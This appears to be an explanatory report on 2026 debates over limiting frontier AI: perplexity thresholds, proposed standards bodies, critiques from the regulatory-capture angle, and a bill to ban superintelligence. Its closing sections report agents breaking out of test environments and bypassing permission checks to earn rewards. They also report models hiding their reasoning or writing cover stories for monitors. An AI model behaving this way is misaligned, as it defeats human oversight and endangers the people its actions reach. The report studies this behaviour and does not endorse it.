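Scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into different tokens. Suppose a second company's model predicts the text in the example above exactly as well, but divides it into two long tokens instead of four short ones. Both models give the whole text a probability of 1 in 64, the first as 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 and the second as 1/8 × 1/8. Yet the second model's perplexity is 8, nearly three times the first model's.

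Suleyman has suggested fixing this by reporting bits per byte, which divides a model's total uncertainty by the text's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the example have six bits of uncertainty about the text, so if it is 12 bytes long, each scores 0.5. The companies would still have to test on the same text, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than one trained mostly on novels.

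Microsoft has already made one direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokens, and Suleyman acknowledges that Microsoft's access to the sample is a special case.

Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from reasoning at run time, as Pachocki concedes. A model that works through a problem for an hour can solve far more than the same model answering at once, but its perplexity is the same. Mowshowitz notes that scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in between, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. A limit just below GPT-5.2's score would therefore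 have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, the more capable of the two. OpenAI proposes using perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which would have to measure the gains that perplexity misses.

Log-perplexity also has an unknown minimum. No model can reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. As models approach the minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Thresholds at equal intervals would then become more and more permissive, so developers would have to place them closer together without knowing how close.

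Diario TI notes that outsiders can't yet check any of these figures because the sample is OpenAI's private code. Publishing it would not solve this, since developers could then train on it and improve their scores without improving their models. An independent body could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could also watch the test.

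Despite these faults, the scores are useful for tracking one company's models over time, and OpenAI gave competitors valuable information by releasing them. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs even if nobody can compare them across companies at first. Amodei has welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, although Anthropic prefers to test what models can do.

### The missing number, enforcer and penalty

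In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that did not. Reuters found that Pachocki had not specified the milestone for passing that limit, how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

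These omissions would matter as soon as a company had a reason to continue. For example, the leading developers might agree to stop at 0.70 until somebody has a reliable successor to today's monitors. One company could then reach 0.70 and announce that it has built such a monitor, and its rivals, wanting more time to catch up, could say it doesn't work. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgment, but they don't say whose judgment would settle the dispute.

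On a podcast in September, Musk proposed that AI companies test one another's models before release, looking for deception or help with biological and nuclear weapons, as Rai reports. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and each developer would have to show its most valuable product to rivals eager to copy it.

OpenAI's leaders used to be more specific about enforcement. They suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers might agree to cap yearly growth in AI capabilities. An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, could audit the most powerful systems and restrict their use. Altman returned to the comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In July, in the *Financial Times*, he proposed a US-led forum. According to SiliconANGLE's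 *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards and give countries and companies that followed them access to the technology. A member that broke the rules would presumably lose that access.

The November essay includes neither the inspectors nor the incentive. However, a few companies can agree on a number faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. Altman has also said that discussing perplexity could advance the Accord, whose signatories promised to develop safety standards. But the Accord is voluntary too, so it would not impose a penalty.

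### Altman's two dangers

Altman was clearer about the role of governments when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. He described two dangers. The first, quoted in indy100's *Sam Altman warns about the potential dangers of AI*, was that "we could lose control of the future to AI", because development might move too fast for people to follow events or step in. He wanted alignment and safety techniques to advance at least as quickly as the models.

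The second danger was that a person, company or country might use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Altman added that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", as Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. This is a fair warning about any company, possibly including OpenAI, that builds dangerous technology because it trusts itself more than its rivals.

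Remedies for one danger can make the other worse. An authority strong enough to stop every reckless developer would itself hold enormous power over AI, while spreading powerful models widely would make them harder to recall. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes the aim as a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest. It rejects both a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions and one where individuals lack broad access to AI and control over it. This describes a good outcome but doesn't help much with deciding who should be able to block a model.

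At the UN, Altman asked for international standards to assess AI capabilities, safety measures and human oversight. He also wanted faster incident reporting and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. He said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments had to shape them, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The essay he and Brockman published ten weeks later does not give governments a role in shaping those decisions.

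### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis has a more developed answer to who decides. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* quotes him describing an intense commercial and geopolitical race that drives progress and leaves safety behind. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within a few years.

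He bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The industry would fund the AI equivalent, which would let it hire specialists and pay for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

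A model that scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks would count as a frontier model, and the body would update the benchmarks as AI improved. The developer would submit the model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangers in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception or attempts to get around its safeguards. Where national security was involved, the body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. It would also encourage developers to vet key staff, protect their networks and fund safety research.

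Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, Hassabis proposes, a model would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market", as quoted in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if necessary, Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Altman called the proposal thoughtful.

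FINRA can discipline stockbrokers because they generally must belong to it to deal with the public. Hassabis's body would have no comparable power over developers until passing its tests became compulsory, so the voluntary stage would work best on the companies that least needed it. Its tests would also take place only shortly before release, a weakness shared by Amodei's June plan.

Industry funding creates a further problem, because the largest companies could press a body that depends on their money to adopt tests they knew they would pass. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic researchers whose models are not at the frontier, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that this avoids the charge of regulatory capture. The exemption would spare small firms from rules written to burden them, but it would not stop the largest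 companies from influencing the tests. Independent board members would help if the companies could not choose them or cut the body's budget.

ITPro doubts that Chinese companies would submit to the American body Hassabis proposes, since the only incentive he offers is access to the US market, and China has called for a global organisation open to every country. Hassabis regards the American body as a starting point for international standards. In his Dublin speech on the agent incidents in October, he called for an international body whose certification requirements would depend on a system's capabilities and risks. He also urged AI companies to adopt the kind of security used in biological and nuclear work. He has supported a British proposal for a global pact on AI.

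### Microsoft and Meta

At the same Dublin summit, Microsoft's Brad Smith called 2026 a sobering year because AI systems had behaved in unexpected ways. Rai reports that he wanted regulation that dealt with security risks without discouraging innovation, and that he did not think AI developers should be beyond the reach of the law. Most of the executives in this debate could agree to this position because it doesn't specify what a regulator could forbid.

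Suleyman has also called for regulation, but his most concrete contribution is publishing the MAI-2 score. According to thezvi, he calls safety and alignment "the absolute number one most important focus for our industry" and thinks coordination is one of the hardest parts. Publishing the score was a real step towards coordination, though Microsoft gave away less than OpenAI did with its own figures, which tell competitors what the leader has achieved. From Microsoft's 0.819, they learn that it is behind OpenAI's best models.

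Zuckerberg's proposal is the least demanding. He favours controls that each company applies to its own models and sees no need for a general slowdown. A company can then act on its own findings without waiting for rivals to agree on a threshold, and one company's dangerous model doesn't delay another's safe one. This is close to Trump's preference for letting the companies police themselves. However, it relies on each company to judge its own risks honestly while competitors are gaining on it, and a cautious developer still doesn't know whether anyone else is being as careful, which is the difficulty OpenAI described.

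The proposals compare as follows, with "left open" where the executives have not named anyone.

| Company | Who sets the limits | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Congress, with a federal agency setting the capability thresholds | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | The government, which could block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI (November essay) | Developers, by agreement | Left open | Left open |
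| Google DeepMind | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | The same body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, failing models could not enter the US market |
| Microsoft | Lawmakers | Left open | Left open |
| Meta | Each company for itself | The company | The company |

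## The case that the warnings are exaggerated or self-serving

Most of the executives' proposals would eventually give someone the power to delay or block a competitor's model. Critics of the warnings make three separate claims: that AI is less dangerous than the executives say, that the rules they want would shield their own companies from competition, and that talk of catastrophe advertises AI while drawing attention away from the harm it already does.

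A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, thinks the danger is overblown. But he also calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), so he presumably doesn't think they work as advertising. Someone who fears extinction could still believe that Amodei's rules would mostly benefit Anthropic.

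### Is the danger overstated?

Trump has put this most bluntly. In mid-September 2026 he called the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker. Trump told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax," according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. He conceded that "we have to be careful" but saw no reason to stop an industry. Calling something a hoax means accusing somebody of deception, and Trump did not explain why AI would stay under control. His administration has since acted as if part of the danger were real. About two months after the call, members of his AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

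LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often compared to a Nobel Prize for computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. At an event in Seoul in October, he said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, according to iNews24. He added that it does not understand the physical world well enough and improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on "leaky" test environments and says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked of them.

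LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is large. An agent can break into a network or write its successor's training code without understanding the physical world, and these are among the abilities that most worry Amodei. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against warnings of a robot uprising than against warnings of a botnet. He also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But governments impose those standards on aircraft makers, which is roughly what Amodei asked for in June.

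In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, and reject treating it as a separate species. They expect its effects to arrive over decades, because a hospital or a bank has to redesign its work and satisfy its regulators before it hands anything important to AI. That would leave time to notice failures and fix them. However, slow adoption would not protect against an agent that escapes from its developer's own test, because it could cause harm before anyone adopts it.

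Much of the argument in September was about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the probability of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

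Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such estimates guesswork made to look mathematical by the use of percentages. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for examining the steps by which a catastrophe would happen. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse, and they usually find that new risks resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies. When an interviewer pressed Coxon for specifics, he mentioned a new virus and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* describes events like these as crises that could kill people without ending civilisation.

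This is a good objection to the 10 per cent figure, but if nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can show that it is small. The Breakthrough paper accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

*'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang, however, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero in a CBS interview in September. He considers concerns about safety legitimate but says the dire public warnings have no basis in science, and he wants companies to put their engineers to work on safety and verification instead. His position is a better reply to Coxon than to Amodei, whose most specific warning concerned a botnet and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which Huang could accept without changing his estimate.

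Huang has also been less consistent than his 0% figure suggests. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang did not adopt Trump's word "hoax" at the summit and had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. That is close to what Amodei proposes.

Many specialists put the danger well above zero. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. These answers count against the idea that only people with a financial stake in AI believe in the danger. But they are opinions, and the Breakthrough writers could fairly ask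 how respondents arrived at their percentages.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

The argument that regulation would protect Anthropic and OpenAI applies an idea from economics that is older than the AI industry. It doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why an industry might seek out rules. A government can do things for established companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping new competitors out. Each company gains a great deal from such a rule while each customer loses only a little, so the companies organise to get it and the customers hardly notice. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, the idea behind the term "regulatory capture". One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board,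 which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, uses the same example against Amodei.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit even from a rule that costs it money. If the rule burdens competitors more heavily, they produce less or charge more, and the market price rises. The company profits when the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the company to sell at a loss, and it can work even if its rivals stay in business.

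Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how moral campaigners and businesses can support the same regulation for different reasons. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the laws because they closed legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, while the bootleggers quietly profited. In the AI debate, safety researchers would be the Baptists and frontier developers the bootleggers. Amodei could be both, since he fears AI and also sells it.

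### What $20 million costs

Suppose a law requires risk assessments and audits that cost a developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. One version covers every developer, and another exempts those with annual revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue with no exemption | Share of revenue with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
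| $47 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

With no exemption, the smallest company pays a fifth of its revenue for audits and might never enter the market. If weaker competition lets the largest company raise prices by just 0.1 per cent without losing customers, it takes in another $47 million and is $27 million better off after paying for its own audits.

The exemption spares the smallest company but not the one just above the threshold, which still pays about 92 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does. It also gives companies a reason to stay below the threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more but owes $20 million. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the requirements or by charging larger companies for the audits of smaller ones.

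Exemptions also carry a safety risk. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and several billion dollars from investors could train a dangerous model, and the exemption would leave the model unexamined. A threshold based on computing power would catch that start-up, but it would bring back the problem of the fixed cost.

### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks has made the case about competition more persistently than anyone. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, and compared disclosure about AI models to the labels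 on food and medicine. Anthropic still points to the exemptions for smaller developers in the bills it has supported, according to Freedom Bunker. Thresholds answer much of the criticism if legislators set them high enough, though they don't help companies just above them.

Sacks also objects to the time that approval would take. In August 2026 he called testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait to renew their driving licences. He said developers would queue for tests, and noted that American regulators take years to approve new aircraft and medicines. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would be asked to submit models no more than 30 days before release, but an overworked agency could easily miss that deadline. A start-up with one product and a few months' cash could not survive a long delay. However, if only frontier models have to queue, the delays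 would fall mostly on frontier developers, so Sacks's objection is a better argument against slow regulation than evidence of regulatory capture.

Sacks fears that whoever controls the agency could use it for censorship. He expects regulators to hold back a model until its developer addresses their objections about disinformation, Freedom Bunker reports. Guarding against both censorship and capture is difficult, because letting the industry fund and staff the regulator, as Hassabis's model partly would, makes the agency harder for politicians to misuse but easier for the largest companies to capture.

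Critics also doubt that the embedded evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR, which Amodei named as the sort of group he had in mind, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These connections strengthen the case for letting the government assign the evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

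A federal approval process may do the most harm to competitors that publish their models. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed company, and says that its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and would catch up if the federal government didn't intervene. A cautious regulator might not approve an open model at all, because if the approval were later reversed, the developer couldn't recall the published weights as it could withdraw access to a closed model. According to TVW, LeCun makes the related argument that "capture and centralized control" is the biggest danger from AI because AI will mediate what people read and hear.

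The capture argument is plausible for audits and tests, whose costs are largely fixed. It is much less convincing for Amodei's waiting period, which would delay the companies with the strongest models by up to 90 days and have little effect on a start-up that trails them. The rivals that most threaten Anthropic today, OpenAI and Google, are also so large that a $20 million cost would barely affect them.

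### Why not just slow down?

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He adds that they already have selfish reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a company whose model enables a major cyberattack could face enormous product liability claims. He says it will look like blackmail if they insist on their preferred regulation first.

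Bessent agrees. In an interview in early October he said, "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership". When the interviewer mentioned executives who asked for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). By then Hassabis had proposed a standards body and Amodei a three-step plan, so the complaint about missing solutions doesn't fit either of them, though neither had a solution he could carry out alone. Bessent also wants to keep the lead over China, but he did not explain how American companies should slow down without risking it.

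Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down by themselves for a while, but a promise between them would not bind Google, Meta or xAI, which could catch up. If Sacks is right about the duopoly, catching up would take some time, and the two leaders could use that time to show that their warnings are sincere.

An agreement between the two companies, which might need an antitrust exemption, could also save them a lot of money. Neither can safely cut its spending while the other keeps building, but they could cut together, and they would save money even if AI posed no danger. This is why Sacks uses the word "cartel", and why any exemption would need to cover safety measures without letting the companies coordinate prices or investment.

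Huang thinks the companies want to escape laws as well as write them. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he told CBS. The request for antitrust exemptions supports his claim, but on liability Amodei's November outline does not, because it keeps the ordinary law of negligence.

### Advertising and distraction

A warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has criticised how news outlets decide who counts as an expert on AI. Taking up her point, Prospect notes that enthusiasts and doomsayers both describe the technology as immensely powerful, while sceptics are heard much less. In this view, a journalist who asks only whether AI will save or destroy humanity has accepted the industry's description of its product.

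ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes how, in September, the two companies used the attention after Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, and Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

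The warnings would be risky advertising. Big Technology says that politicians have used them to call for hearings and pauses, which could slow the companies when they must grow quickly to justify their valuations. Anthropic's record share offering in November shows that the warnings did not scare investors away, but the company's rapid growth, rather than the warnings, may have attracted them.

Some critics say the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers, including military AI systems that "are already used to kill people". In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws public attention away from data centres and weapons while executives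 grow rich. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes a similar case. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and points to established methods of risk assessment, according to the institute's *Press Archives*. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that the fixation on the end of the world has made present harms worse.

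Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about various risks.

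The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of one danger means less fear of another. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that doom stories make people worry less about other dangers, but weaker evidence about Congress. Participants could worry about a second problem in almost no time, while a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has one less month for surveillance or discrimination. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines, not to the months of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

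The events of that autumn don't look much like distraction either. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the city's data-centre moratorium in October, and Democrats planned many bills on AI and data centres after winning Congress. Public alarm may have helped the campaigns against data centres as much as it competed with them for attention. Military AI or surveillance may still have received less attention than it would have otherwise.

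### Motive and accuracy

Amodei and Altman voiced these fears before they founded their AI companies, so they could not have been trying to raise those companies' share prices. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei, who was not then working in technology, debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. According to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman's statement is weaker evidence because he co-founded OpenAI later that year.

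Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, who has spent years assessing corporate claims, wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But sincere people can be wrong, and they can also benefit from what they believe. A company can also profit from people's fear of a danger that is real.

A profit motive changes how much a listener should learn from an executive's warning. Suppose the listener starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. A disinterested executive would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the model was dangerous and 30 per cent of the time if it was safe, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25 per cent. Now suppose that warnings are so profitable that the executive issues one 90 per cent of the time either way. The estimate should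 then stay at 10 per cent, because the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety.

Reassurances about AI deserve the same skepticism, because the people offering them also have interests at stake. In January, Huang said executives who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted" and advocating for themselves, TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports, but he sells chips, and a slowdown in AI would hurt his sales. LeCun calls language models limited, and his company is betting on a different kind of AI. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups generally gain from lighter rules.

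## The case that the companies should stop

People who want AI development to stop mostly take the executives' warnings at face value. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The argument for stopping starts from the developers' statements that their systems could escape human control and that nobody yet has a method that reliably prevents it. Its proponents hold that nobody may impose such a danger on other people without their consent, so the developers should stop, and governments should stop them if they won't.

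### From a warning to a halt

The executives themselves assert the first premise, and their senior researchers come close to asserting the second. Pachocki expects OpenAI's main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Hubinger, at Anthropic, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

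The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, applies the argument to superintelligence. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans without knowing how to do it safely, and that with current methods and understanding, the attempt would go catastrophically wrong. His claim is about AI that nobody has built, so a company could accept it and keep improving today's models. Anyone who wants a halt now also has to explain why the companies couldn't continue and stop just before the danger point.

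One reason to stop now is that the companies might not recognize in advance when a model will become unmanageable. A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. A developer waiting for clear evidence of danger could be relying on tests that its model had already learned to fool. As AI does more of the research that improves AI, the time between a manageable model and an unmanageable one could also shorten. These are good reasons not to plan on a last-minute stop, but they don't establish that the present generation is the last safe one.

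The premise about consent needs qualifying, because people impose risks on strangers whenever they drive. Those risks are small, and the law limits them. By contrast, the median AI researcher in a survey that Scher cites put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at roughly 10 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance would be far more than any government accepts from an airline.

Sanders's co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, says no other industry bases its safety commitments on its own tolerance for risk. His point supports public control of AI more directly than a halt. A legislature could consent on the public's behalf to slower, licensed development, which is roughly what Amodei wants. But Congress can consent only for Americans, and a machine that escaped control would endanger everyone else too.

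### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get the department's approval before releasing it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

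The sponsors' statement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so.

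Unlike the later wording, the earlier wording would probably impose a permanent ban on a model that equals a competent professional at law, medicine, programming and translation but surpasses nobody. Neither version specifies which humans the model is compared with. A model might outperform the average adult in most fields years before it outperformed the best specialists. The other half of the definition is easier to understand but harder to test, because no inspector can safely find out whether a system could overthrow a government.

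In practice, the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" might matter more. Roll Call lists three of these: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. A model can have any of them long before it becomes superintelligent, so regulators could act earlier. But deception is a broad category, and the department would have to distinguish a poker program that bluffs from a model that hides its reasoning from a safety monitor.

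Casar also says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He wants to halt the development of AI that can build new AI in place of people, whereas Amodei's waiting period would only delay it.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though this might be useless against a system that had already escaped. The bill's safety benefit would therefore come mainly from the pause and the precursor rules.

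The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad. The domestic pause would not depend on those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the Democrats take over in January 2027. El-Sayed, who campaigned for a pause, will be in the Senate by then. But Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it. If he vetoed the bill,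 overriding him would require two-thirds of both chambers.

Not all advocates of tougher rules support the sponsors yet. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable agreement that outsiders could verify.

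### Dissent inside the companies

Some of the people asking for restraint work or have worked for the companies. Employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay of almost the same name. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, about ten weeks before it went public, when anyone with a stake in the company had a reason not to alarm investors. His timing is evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show whether he was right.

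Others have backed a ban without leaving their companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, saying superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the sponsors that the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe, the Los Angeles Times reports.

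The broadest account of staff opinion appeared on 24 November. Axios reporter Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control.

Mills's sources blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Suppose an agent has to retrieve a file, and the scoring program checks only whether it succeeds. If the agent bypasses a permission check undetected, it still earns the full reward, and training makes it more likely to break the rules next time. More capable agents find more of these shortcuts.

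The models have also become harder to oversee. According to the same sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the monitors. An engineer might then read an innocent explanation of how the agent obtained the file and approve its work.

Some insiders believe that researchers can fix these faults. Others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies, which would prevent outsiders from misusing them. But unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and a company could still use an internal model to build the next model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow down releases.

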